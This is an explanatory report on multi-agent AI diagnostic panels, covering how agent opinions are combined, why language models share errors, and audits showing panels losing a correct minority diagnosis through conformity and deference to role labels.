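# Diagnostic errors by clinical AI systems: how majority opinion can reject a correct diagnosis and whether a senior reviewer can recover it

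## How does a panel of AI specialists reach a diagnosis?

In a multi-agent diagnostic system, several AI "specialists" assess the same patient, and a set procedure combines their opinions into one diagnosis. Researchers build these systems on language models and borrow the design from hospitals, where more than one doctor often reviews a hard case. They hope one specialist will catch what another misses. Sometimes only one specialist reaches the right diagnosis, and a majority vote rejects it. A senior reviewer who reads the specialists' reasons may keep that diagnosis, but may also reject correct diagnoses that a vote would have kept.

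### One model in several roles

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next words. Given a patient's notes and a question, it writes an answer. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and a place in a larger procedure. The role is usually only a few lines of text at the top of the input. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) build each specialist from a prompt that names a specialty and adds a note on what to look for in the case. One "neurologist" prompt includes a note to look at the patient's wide-based gait and an artery that did not show up on the scan.

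The "cardiologist" and the "neurologist" on a panel are often the same model, run twice with different instructions. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, tested six medical panel systems and in each run used the same model for every role, from the specialists to the final decision-maker, so that any change in accuracy would come from the collaboration and not from a stronger model. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) describes five agents, including a patient, a doctor and a specialist, that all run on GPT-4.1. Giving an agent a job title doesn't train it further, so two agents on one model have learned from exactly the same text, unlike a human cardiologist and neurologist, who have seen different patients.

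Some designs use different models. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes agents for particular kinds of data, such as electrocardiograms or heart ultrasounds, and leaves the final decision to a human clinician.

A system also needs a way to choose the panel's members. Some systems use the same roles for every patient, while others let an agent choose. The triage agent in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) picks up to five specialists from a list that includes dentists and pharmacists as well as cardiologists. The prompt in *MedRoute* (2026) calls for three to seven and discourages narrow subspecialties. Errors can start at this step, before any agent has given an opinion. Zhu and colleagues found that one system sent a microscope slide of cervical tissue to a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but not to a pathologist.

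### Four ways to combine opinions

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man has sudden, severe chest pain that has spread to his back. A blood test for heart damage comes back slightly high, and his blood pressure is much lower in the left arm than in the right. The cardiologist agent and the emergency physician agent both answer "heart attack". The vascular surgeon agent answers "aortic dissection", a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery, and cites the difference in blood pressure. If the surgeon is right, the other agents' error would be dangerous, because the usual treatment for a heart attack includes blood thinners, which can worsen the bleeding from a dissection.

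The simplest procedure is a vote on independent answers. Each agent answers without seeing the others' answers, and the program adopts the most common one, so heart attack wins two to one. The program counts answers without weighing the reasons for them, so the blood pressure reading has no influence once the agents have answered. The procedure is based on the second opinion in hospitals, although doctors who seek one rarely decide by counting votes. Some versions don't assign specialties. Lu and colleagues compared their own system with a vote among agents that all receive the same prompt, and with "self-consistency", which draws ten answers from one model and takes the most common.

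In the next arrangement, the agents discuss the case before they vote. Each reads the others' answers and may revise its own. In *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026), the main panel runs for three rounds, and then a moderator agent takes the majority's choice. This arrangement imitates the multidisciplinary meeting, where clinicians from several specialties discuss a patient and agree on a diagnosis or treatment plan. Riccio and colleagues point out that a real meeting is more flexible than most imitations of it, because a laboratory result can raise a new possibility halfway through, and the team then calls in someone else.

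For the man with chest pain, the surgeon agent's point about the arms might persuade the cardiologist agent during discussion, and dissection would then win two to one. Or the surgeon agent might switch to the majority's wrong answer. The final vote would then be unanimous and would not show that any agent had disagreed.

ReConcile, one of the six systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, uses a variant that weights each vote by the confidence attached to it. If the weights simply added up, a surgeon at 0.9 would outvote two colleagues at 0.5 and 0.3, but would lose to two colleagues at 0.6 and 0.5. A confident member can therefore override the rest of the panel, whether that member is right or wrong.

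Other systems replace the vote with a single report, which a lead agent drafts after reading all the opinions. In MedAgents, also among the six, the specialists then review the draft, and the cycle repeats until they agree or reach a round limit. A decision-maker agent then gives the answer. The moderator in *MedRoute* summarizes the specialists' diagnoses and decides from that summary. This approach also imitates the multidisciplinary meeting, specifically the written recommendation that comes out of it. The final answer depends heavily on what the report includes. "Findings favor a heart attack; a vascular cause is less likely" would be a fair summary of the three opinions on the man with chest pain, but it omits the one measurement that points the other way.

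The last method is arbitration by a senior agent. The arbitrator receives the patient's notes and each specialist's opinion and reasons, and may overrule the majority. It imitates the attending physician, the senior doctor in an American hospital who is responsible for a patient's care and can consult specialists without having to follow them. CAMP, the system that Lu and colleagues built, uses this method when its specialists disagree. An arbitrator could overrule the two votes for a heart attack because a heart attack does not readily explain the difference between the man's arms, while a dissection explains it and can also damage the heart. With another patient, it could wrongly overrule the majority and accept a rare disease that the patient does not have.

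Real systems do not always fit one of these descriptions. MDAgents, for example, first sorts questions by difficulty. Easy questions go to a single agent. Moderately difficult ones go to several experts who work in parallel, and then a decision-maker chooses the final answer. The hardest go through a series of teams, each with its own leader. Whether the decision-maker arbitrates or just repeats the majority depends on its instructions and on how much of the original case it receives. In the Multi-Agent Conversation system, a supervisor agent also issues the final decision, but only after it finds that the panel has reached a consensus.

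### Naming a diagnosis and judging a list

Published tests of AI panels set two different tasks, and a result on one does not carry over directly to the other.

One task is to name a single diagnosis, usually by choosing among lettered options. Zhu and colleagues converted all six of their datasets to this multiple-choice format and dropped the open-ended questions from the datasets that use images. A panel of three can then give three different answers, which leaves no majority, so the system needs a rule for ties.

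The other task is to accept or reject each diagnosis on a list of candidates. Lu and colleagues give their agents the notes from a hospital stay, with the final diagnoses hidden, and a shuffled list that mixes the patient's real diagnoses with false ones. The agents vote on each diagnosis separately. For the man with chest pain, the list might include heart attack, aortic dissection, high blood pressure and pneumonia. All three agents accept high blood pressure and reject pneumonia, but the panel rejects aortic dissection by two votes to one.

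A panel can more easily reject a correct diagnosis when it works from a list than when it answers a multiple-choice question. In a multiple-choice question, the other agents normally have to agree on a particular wrong answer to defeat the correct one. On a list, they only have to doubt the correct diagnosis, and they may do so for unrelated reasons. The panel can also make the opposite error and add a disease the patient does not have.

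The man's case also counts as one decision in the naming task but four on the list. Lu and colleagues therefore report both F1, which balances missed diagnoses against false ones, and the share of patients whose whole list was correct. A single agent using the model Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.68 on F1 but got the whole list right for only 44.25 percent of patients.

### Where the "correct" answer comes from

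Nobody can call a majority wrong without a reference to compare it with. Four sources are common, and each can itself be mistaken.

Lu and colleagues use discharge records, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. They count a diagnosis as correct if the treating doctors wrote it down, but those doctors may have been wrong or may have left out a minor condition. The researchers also used a language model to help extract the diagnoses from free text, which could have introduced more errors. They drew the false candidates from other patients' diagnoses, so if a patient had one of those conditions and nobody recorded it, an agent that correctly accepted it would be marked wrong. The study kept only records with at most three final diagnoses, so its patients' records are probably simpler than those of many people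 on a hospital ward.

Examination keys avoid some of this, because the question writer decides the answer and constructs the case to fit. MedQA, for example, is a widely used set of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. A key can still contain mistakes or become outdated, but the bigger weakness is probably that the cases are too neat. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark questions simplify how patients present and leave out how their condition develops over time. Many of the questions are also not about diagnosis. The MedQA example in their paper asks how a chemotherapy drug works, and another of their datasets, PubMedQA, asks whether a research abstract supports a "yes", a "no" or a "maybe". Some of the "correct minority views" in such tests are therefore correct answers about pharmacology or about reading a paper.

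A third source is a panel of human experts. Zhu and colleagues had three medical experts examine 400 samples to set a standard for judging faults in their agents' discussions. The experts' agreement averaged 0.631 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then treated the majority verdict as correct. This is ordinary practice, but it has the same problem this report examines, because an expert who was right when the other two were wrong would be counted as wrong.

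Autopsy is the closest thing to observing the disease directly, and its findings can contradict what the treating doctors wrote. But only some patients who die are autopsied, and they are not typical of patients in general. Some fatal conditions, such as heart rhythm disturbances, can also leave little or no visible trace. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues had autopsy findings to check against.

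### Splits, recoveries and wrong overturns

A split is a case, or a single candidate diagnosis, on which panel members disagree. A correct minority is the member or members who hold the right diagnosis while most of the panel holds a wrong one. The panel for the man with chest pain split two to one, and its vascular surgeon was the correct minority. The arbitrator is the senior reviewer, human or AI, who sees the panel's opinions and decides, and may overrule the majority.

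An arbitrator makes a recovery when it replaces a wrong majority answer with the correct minority answer, and a wrong overturn when it replaces a correct majority answer with a wrong one. Any arbitrator that can do the first can also do the second, so recoveries alone cannot show that it helps. Net gain accounts for both by subtracting wrong overturns from recoveries and dividing by the total number of cases. In 1,000 cases, 40 recoveries and 25 wrong overturns give a net gain of 1.5 percent, while 40 recoveries and 55 wrong overturns give a net loss of 1.5 percent.

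Scoring also depends on an accurate reference diagnosis. If the discharge record for the man with chest pain wrongly listed a heart attack, a researcher would mark the arbitrator wrong for correctly overturning the majority and diagnosing a dissection.

### Use in hospitals by late 2026

Panels of this kind remain mostly a research subject. Ardic's 2026 review of clinical agents in general, *Clinical AI agents*, found mainly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual work, with little prospective evaluation in routine care. Microsoft's diagnostic panel had run only on simulated cases when it drew wide press coverage in October 2026, and the company gave no start date for its planned hospital study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*.

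Cancer care has come closest to using agents in real meetings, though more for support than for diagnosis. In December 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced approval for a two-phase evaluation and pilot at Oxford University Hospitals. The agents join the cancer team's existing meetings through Microsoft Teams and answer questions about their recommendations, but humans make the decision. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* reports a test at the Mayo Clinic in which agents used past records to write patient summaries for such meetings.

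In October 2026, the Chinese company Tairex announced a product that is nearer to a diagnostic panel. It runs agents from several specialties on one case and shows doctors where they disagree. According to EconoTimes' *Tairex Introduces AI System for Joint Review of Complex Medical Cases*, the company named no hospital that would use it and no launch date, although its wider platform had been in public beta with eight hospitals in Beijing and Guangxi since November 2025. AI tools that work alone are much more established. Radiologists at Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou use one almost every day for the first reading of scans, but a doctor still makes the final diagnosis, 杨 reported in *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（上）* (2026).

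## How can most of a panel be wrong when one member is right?

The usual argument for voting comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It applies to a group that decides between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* sets out, the theorem assumes that each member is right more than half the time (competence) and that one member's error makes another's no more likely (independence). If both assumptions hold, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100 percent as the group grows. If members are right less than half the time, extra members make the majority less accurate.

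### Three independent members

Suppose three agents must accept or reject one candidate diagnosis, and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent. Exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), because any of the three can be the one that is wrong. Only one is right 18.9 percent of the time, and none are right 2.7 percent of the time. The majority vote is right when at least two agents are right, which happens 78.4 percent of the time, 8.4 points more often than for a single agent.

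The vote is wrong in the remaining 21.6 percent of cases, and in most of them one agent had the right answer. Even when Condorcet's assumptions hold exactly, chance alone produces a correct minority in almost a fifth of all cases, so it doesn't require an unusual case or a badly designed panel. These errors are easy to locate, since reviewing every split vote finds seven in eight of them. Deciding the splits is harder, because the majority is right in 70 percent of them.

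### When members share their errors

Now suppose one case in five is a trap, where the obvious reading is wrong. Each agent is right on only 20 percent of traps and 82.5 percent of the other cases, so its overall accuracy is still 70 percent. Within each kind of case, the agents err independently, as before.

| Outcome | Independent errors | One case in five is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 34.3% | 45.1% |
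| Two right | 44.1% | 30.5% |
| Only one right (correct minority) | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| None right | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| Majority vote right | 78.4% | 75.6% |

The vote loses less than three points of accuracy, but its errors are now much harder to find. Splits with a correct minority have become less common, and unanimous errors have roughly quadrupled. When all three agents agree, they are wrong 19 percent of the time, up from 7 percent. In those cases there is no disagreement to prompt a review. CAMP, for instance, calls on its arbitrator only when specialists disagree, so it would not review a unanimous error.

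A bigger panel doesn't solve this. A very large panel would be right on nearly all the ordinary cases but wrong on nearly all the traps, so its accuracy would level off at 80 percent. If the members' errors were independent, it would almost never be wrong.

Most of a panel can be wrong even if its members don't influence each other. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors, and many expert panels, judge a single shared body of evidence. If that evidence misleads one member, it will tend to mislead the rest. In the invented case of the man with chest pain, the clue to a torn aorta was the difference in blood pressure between his arms. If the nurse had measured only one arm, no agent could have noticed it, however many were on the panel.

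Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, proposes preserving the theorem by holding the common causes of the votes fixed. In the example above, that means looking at traps and ordinary cases separately. The agents are then independent, but they are no longer competent on the traps. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a review also titled *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between the assumptions of independence and competence.

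### How often language models err together

In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why language models share errors: overlapping training text, similar biases from the later training that shapes a model's behavior, and prompts that steer every agent toward the same idea. Since 2025, several groups have measured these shared errors.

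*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. But models from the same company agreed more often than others when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

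The accuracy of a panel's verdict on a diagnosis depends on whether its members err on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the trap example, it is about 0.30. Kohli converted the average correlation into a number of "effective" independent votes using a formula from survey statistics: k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of members and r is the average correlation. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.7.

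All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with the 0.02 percent expected under independence. The vote scored 72.0 percent, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Mixing developers didn't help much either, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide four to six effective votes on these tasks, though the comparison favors the people because their own majority supplied the reference answers.

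The average correlation between pairs of members can also fail to show how often all of them are wrong together. If three members are each wrong half the time, and no two members' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together in a quarter of cases or in none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and tests it on 67 models available in June 2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice what the pairwise correlations predicted. Because this rate rests on only 17 problems, its plausible range is wide, from 3 to 8 percent.

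Neither a vote nor an arbitrator who only chooses among the members' answers can recover a diagnosis that no member gave, so the share of cases that every member gets wrong limits the panel's accuracy. That limit may be lower when a panel has to name a diagnosis without a list of options. Chen gave models graduate-level science questions without the answer choices, and for 12.7 percent of the questions, none of the models was right. Providing answer choices probably makes shared ignorance look rarer than it is, because with enough models one of them will guess correctly.

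The closest evidence to clinical panels comes from a radiology study, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 200 written multiple-choice questions to 34 models and formed four panels of three. On average, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9 percent of questions. The panels were wrong on 17 percent overall, so about a third of their errors were unanimous. In the worked examples, that share is an eighth with independent errors and 44 percent with traps.

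The researchers then gave every model the same passages from an online radiology reference. The panels' overall error rate fell to 14.5 percent, but unanimous errors rose slightly, to 6.5 percent. The rise was about one question per panel, so it proves little, but one would expect it when members share their evidence.

Some questions in the radiology test also contained recognizable traps. On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient, and every model got two of those 15 wrong. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. Confidence averaged 88 out of 100 on the risky errors and 95 on correct answers, so it gave little warning. A short explanation written by a clinician raised average accuracy from 73.5 to 94.1 percent. The clinician knew the answer when writing it, so no hospital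 could expect a gain that large, but the result suggests that better information about a trap helps more than another vote.

Models that share an error often outvote a model that is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from three companies discussed each of 1,754 general questions for two rounds before voting. The vote was right on 74.3 percent of the questions, close to the figure in the trap example. On another 10.0 percent only one model was right, and on the remaining 15.7 percent none was. Conformity could explain some of the wrong votes, since the models had read each other's answers before the final vote.

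Results from other fields are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so on 14 percent a correct answer lost the vote. With 15 models, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

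Designers can choose panel members that fail differently, though the results so far are modest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares panels selected for diversity with other panels of equal ability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, but on a broad test of academic knowledge the difference was less than one question in 100. On the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100, mostly because they failed to reach a majority more often. Correct answers also fell by 1.2 per 100, so the result is mixed for panels that decide by vote alone. Diversity is more useful when a panel has an arbitrator, who then sees a disagreement instead of a wrong majority answer.

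Most of these tests used different models, but clinical panels often run one model in several roles, which gives even less reason to expect independence. When Wind and colleagues had each of eight models answer repeatedly and put its own answers to a vote, average accuracy rose only from 79.3 to 80.0 percent. Lu and colleagues varied the number of specialists in CAMP on 200 cases. The F1 score rose from 64.8 with one specialist to 69.0 with three, then stayed between 67 and 68 with four to seven. They concluded that the extra specialists repeated points the panel already had.

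### Why diagnosis produces wrong majorities

A majority can be wrong for reasons particular to medicine, such as treating the absence of a late sign as evidence against an early disease. Two of three specialists did this in a case of mastitis that Lu and colleagues report. How much an absent sign should count depends on how often the sign appears at that stage of the disease. For example, a sign might appear in 90 percent of advanced cases, 20 percent of early ones and 5 percent of patients without the disease. If the chance of disease was 50 percent beforehand, the sign's absence cuts the chance of advanced disease to about 10 percent, but the chance of early disease only to about 46 percent. An agent that has learned mainly what advanced cases look like will reject both early and advanced disease when the sign is absent, and other agents built on the same model will probably do the same.

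A missing term in the notes can lead a specialist to reject a correct diagnosis, just as a missing sign can. In another of their cases, a scan report described a large aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, as "left-sided anterior". One specialist rejected the diagnosis, an aneurysm in the left middle cerebral artery, because the notes never named that artery. The other two correctly inferred the artery from the location and the pattern of bleeding. If one of them had also read the notes literally, the majority would have been wrong.

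A panel may also have only one member with the relevant expertise. Suppose a specialist is right 90 percent of the time on a question in their own field, and two colleagues from other fields are right 60 percent of the time. All three meet Condorcet's competence condition, but even if their errors are independent, the majority vote is right only 79 percent of the time, less often than the specialist alone. The two colleagues overrule a correct specialist in 14 percent of cases and correct a mistaken one in fewer than 4 percent. In a brain-imaging case that Zhu and colleagues audited, the deciding agent acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but still sided with the two of three members who were wrong.

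The problem gets worse when members must answer yes or no on subjects they know nothing about. If the two colleagues guessed at random, the vote would be right 70 percent of the time. If they rejected everything unfamiliar, the vote would miss the diagnosis in every patient who had it. Instructions can encourage such rejections. For the plain majority vote they used as a comparison, Lu and colleagues instructed agents to reject a diagnosis if the evidence was absent or weak, so an agent that lacked the expertise to see the evidence would vote against the diagnosis.

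CAMP lets its specialists abstain. In one case, an addiction specialist abstained on a diagnosis of a narrowed neck artery, while a neurologist and a vascular surgeon accepted it. Forcing the addiction specialist to vote would not have changed the result, because the two informed members already had a majority. It could have changed the result if only one of them had been on the panel.

A panel can choose a common disease over the rare one a patient actually has, even when every member reasons well. The studies above don't measure how often this happens on AI panels. Suppose that, of 100 patients who look like the man with chest pain before anyone compares the blood pressure in his arms, 99 are having a heart attack and one has an aortic dissection, and that a clear difference between the arms is 20 times as common in dissection. Finding that difference raises the chance of dissection from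 1 percent to about 17 percent, so a heart attack is still more likely.

When a patient is about five times as likely to have a heart attack as an aortic dissection, an agent that always names the most likely diagnosis will be right about five times in six. But it will miss every dissection, and so will every other agent that reasons the same way. A vascular surgeon agent that suggests dissection will usually be wrong, but a one-in-six chance of a torn aorta is reason enough to order a scan before giving blood thinners. A vote on the most likely diagnosis leaves out the danger of giving those drugs to a patient with a torn aorta.

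## How often do AI panels lose a correct minority diagnosis, and why?

Most medical panels discuss a case before they decide, which gives a member who noticed the decisive finding a chance to convince the others. In tests of these discussions, however, the member who disagreed tended to join the majority, whether or not the majority was right.

### An audit of six panel systems

The largest count of lost minority views comes from MedAgentAudit, a method Zhu and colleagues developed to examine what happens inside a panel between the first opinions and the final answer. They drew 100 questions from each of six medical datasets, three with text only and three with images. They ran every question through six panel systems, each on four different underlying models, which produced 14,400 cases from only 600 different questions.

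The panels were not reliably more accurate than a single model. In the published scores, they scored higher than a single copy of the same model in 57 of the 144 combinations of system, model and dataset, tied in 17 and scored lower in 70. Each score is based on about 100 questions, so many of these differences are probably due to chance.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 label the errors in 720 records of panel discussions, and two clinical experts sorted the labels into ten types of failure. Experts then read another 360 records and found no failure outside these types. For the main count, a different model, Gemini-3-Flash, read the record at fixed steps in each case and marked which failures had occurred, without affecting the panel's work.

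| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Reporting a finding that is not there | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | Ignoring the image or other required input | 4.59% |
| Discussion | A role that does not suit the case | 22.71% |
| Discussion | Generic reasoning from a supposed specialist | 42.73% |
| Discussion | Repeating earlier views | 98.42% |
| Discussion | Leaving incompatible claims unresolved | 9.33% |
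| Decision | Suppressing a correct minority | 5.11% |
| Decision | Deferring to a role label | 28.76% |
| Decision | Ignoring contradictions between members' reasons | 5.48% |
| Decision | Reversing an earlier conclusion without new information | 18.53% |

A case counts once for each type of failure, even if that failure happens several times. The denominators differ between rows because some systems lack the step where a given failure could happen.

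The auditor also makes mistakes. Medical experts checked 400 steps, 20 that it had flagged and 20 that it had cleared for each of ten types of failure. They rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found failures in six of the 200 cleared steps. If those rates applied to suppressed minorities, removing the false flags would lower the 5.11 percent to about 3.9, and adding the missed cases would then raise it to about 6.7. These estimates are rough because the rates pool ten very different types of failure.

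### Correct readings that lost to a majority

The 5.11 percent is 514 of 10,056 cases. The auditor marked this failure only if a panel member had given the correct answer and the panel then kept the majority's wrong answer.

The denominator excludes the questions that MDAgents classified as easy and sent to a single agent. It also excludes ReConcile, the only one of the six systems that settles cases by voting, because its weighted vote produces no written decision for the auditor to examine.

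The 10,056 audited cases include those in which every panel member agreed from the start. The 5.11 percent is therefore the share of all audited cases in which the panel lost a correct minority diagnosis, and the rate among cases that had a correct minority must be higher. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many cases had one, so readers can't calculate that rate from their results.

Losses were more common on harder material and with weaker models. They affected 2.88 percent of cases from MedQA, the licensing-exam questions, but 6.81 percent from the more difficult MedXpertQA and 7.42 percent from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology images. On image questions, panels built on the small Qwen-3VL lost a correct minority in 9.95 percent of cases, against 2.76 percent for Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini-3-Flash was also the auditor and may have favored reasoning like its own. But it was by far the most accurate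 of the four models on MedXpertQA, so at least part of the difference is probably real.

In the brain-imaging case, the radiology agent correctly identified the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, as enlarged. The two other agents read them as normal, and the deciding agent accepted their reading. Enlarged ventricles can mean that fluid is building up or that brain tissue has shrunk, so with a real patient the panel would have dismissed a finding that needs an explanation.

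The audit also found more suppression in later rounds. The rate was 3.75 percent at the first synthesis, where a lead agent merges the opinions into one report, and between 17 and 19 percent at the syntheses and decisions of the second and third rounds.

The higher failure rate in later rounds may reflect which cases reach them rather than an effect of longer discussion. Panels usually settle in the first round and stop, so the audit covered about 4,800 syntheses in the first round, 310 in the second and 96 in the third. The cases that continue are mostly those on which members still disagree, and a panel can suppress a minority view only when its members disagree. The third-round rate also corresponds to only about 18 failures. Still, the rise suggests that when a panel remains divided, more rounds often fail to bring out the correct answer.

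### Repetition, role labels and contradictions

Repeating an earlier view was by far the most common failure. In 98.42 percent of cases, at least one agent assigned to review the discussion restated an opinion without adding evidence or correcting anything. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a typical case contained three or more reviews and one repetitive review was enough for the case to count. Of the individual reviews, 86.89 percent were repetitive. Some of these were harmless, since a reviewer who agrees with a correct answer may have little to add.

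Repetition does harm when the first answer is wrong. In one case, the panel had to decide whether a study supported using ultrasound before placing a needle in the jugular vein. All three specialists said yes, because ultrasound had helped patients whose vein did not visibly widen as they breathed. But that group had only 52 patients, and ultrasound made no difference for the other 188, so the correct answer was "maybe". The radiology agent reviewed the draft, repeated the point about the smaller group and agreed.

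A mistake in reading the case can spread in the same way. One agent looked at a photograph of a skull bone and chose the right answer, but it described the white specimen label as a surgical clamp. No later agent corrected this. The agents began to treat the picture as a scene from an operation, and eventually all chose the wrong answer.

When agents disagree, the agent that combines their opinions often relies on job titles. The auditor found such deference in 28.76 percent of cases. The rate rose from 35 percent at the first synthesis to 69 percent at the third, though the later cases were few and contested. In a case about a pelvic scan, two specialists stood by the same answer in the second round, but the synthesizing agent chose a different one because it came from the agent labeled "Radiology".

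Following the radiologist would have been right for the brain scan with enlarged ventricles. But the same model plays every role on these panels, so the "radiologist" label is poor evidence that one agent reads scans better. The audit found deference in more than 40 percent of cases from each image dataset and in fewer than 25 percent from each text dataset. Deferring to a label can therefore overrule a majority, but without any check on which diagnosis is correct.

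Specialist agents can also agree on an answer while disagreeing about the facts behind it. In one cancer-staging question, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible rules for counting affected lymph nodes. The lead agent called this a difference in terminology and never determined which rule was correct. The auditor found ignored contradictions in 5.48 percent of cases overall. The rate rose from 3 percent in first syntheses to 53 percent in second syntheses and 70 percent in third.

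### What discussion does to a lone correct agent

An audit of finished discussions can't easily separate the effect of the discussion from the difficulty of the case. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, recorded every agent's vote before and after a single exchange. Three agents with different specialist roles analyzed a question separately and voted. A coordinator summarized their analyses in a short report, each agent read it and voted again, and a final step chose the answer.

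The researchers ran this procedure with three open models on 1,272 MedQA questions and 2,000 medical questions in Vietnamese. The ranges below cover all six combinations of model and question set.

On 3 to 21 percent of all questions, at least one agent voting separately was right but the most common first answer was wrong, so the panel could lose a correct answer. The rate was lowest for the largest model on MedQA and highest for the smallest model on the Vietnamese questions.

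The agents then read the report. When the first votes split two to one and the lone agent was right, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59 to 72 percent of cases. This was almost as often as the lone agent switched when it was wrong (63 to 78 percent).

When exactly one agent was right at the start, discussion led to the right final answer in 22 to 35 percent of cases. But discussion also turned correct majorities into wrong answers, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Final accuracy was always within 1.2 percentage points of the accuracy of a simple vote on the agents' first answers.

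A panel of three Qwen3-32B agents split two to one on about 220 MedQA questions per run. The majority was right on about 133 of these, the lone agent on about 61, and no agent on the rest. After discussion, the panel was right on about 126, seven fewer than if it had kept the initial majority answers. A vote among five separate answers from a single copy of the model was right on about 153 of the same questions.

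Panels that mixed different models also lost correct answers. When all three models worked as a panel on the Vietnamese questions, at least one member was right on 85.7 percent of them, but the panel's final answer was right on only 69.7 percent. Most of the new agreement came from the weakest model, whose own accuracy rose from 47.5 to 63.1 percent as it moved toward the others. The two stronger models barely changed.

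In another version, where the agents read each other's full analyses instead of the short report, a correct lone agent still switched to the majority's answer about two-thirds of the time. The short report may leave out the detail that made the lone agent right, but that probably doesn't fully explain the switching.

### Why agreement becomes a poor warning

Disagreement is useful to a hospital even when the panel can't resolve it, because the system can answer the questions its agents agree on and defer the rest to a clinician. This works only if agreement is a sign that the answer is right.

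Discussion made agreement more common and less reliable. On MedQA, the agents were unanimous on 56–90 percent of questions before discussion and 84–97 percent after it. Across both question sets, all three agreed on a wrong answer for 5–19 percent of questions before discussion and 8–30 percent after it.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the loss with a statistic called AUROC. This is the chance that the panel agreed less on a randomly chosen question it got wrong than on a randomly chosen question it got right, with a tie counting as half. A value of 50 percent is no better than a coin toss. The AUROC fell from 62–69 percent before discussion to 54–57 percent after it.

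A clinician who sees only a unanimous final vote can't tell whether the agents agreed from the start or first split two to one and then converged. On MedQA, unanimous panels were right 81 to 94 percent of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58 to 63 percent of the time when they had first split.

The Qwen3-32B panel was wrong on 16.7 percent of MedQA questions. Suppose a hospital had a clinician review the fifth of questions on which the panel agreed least. If the hospital measured agreement by the first votes, the error rate on the remaining questions would fall to 10.2 percent. If it used the final votes, the rate would fall only to 15.5 percent, so the review would achieve very little.

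Convergence is not harmful in itself. In a simulated panel where only the wrong lone agents switched, unanimity rose just as much, but agreement stayed about as informative as before. When right and wrong agents switched at the same rate, disagreement became nearly as weak a warning as in the real panel.

A system can avoid this loss, with no additional model calls, by storing the votes its agents cast before they read each other's answers. Even a record of whether any agent changed its vote was about as useful for identifying errors as the first votes.

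These results come from open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3 ran with its reasoning mode off. The questions were multiple choice, and the agents had only one exchange. Stronger models might defend a correct answer better, though the audit by Zhu and colleagues, which included GPT-5.2, also found panels that dropped a correct answer.

### How little it takes to change an agent's answer

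The agents in that experiment had read an account of their colleagues' reasoning, so some of the switching may have been a reasonable response to an argument rather than conformity. Conformity means changing an answer because others hold a different one, without new evidence about the case.

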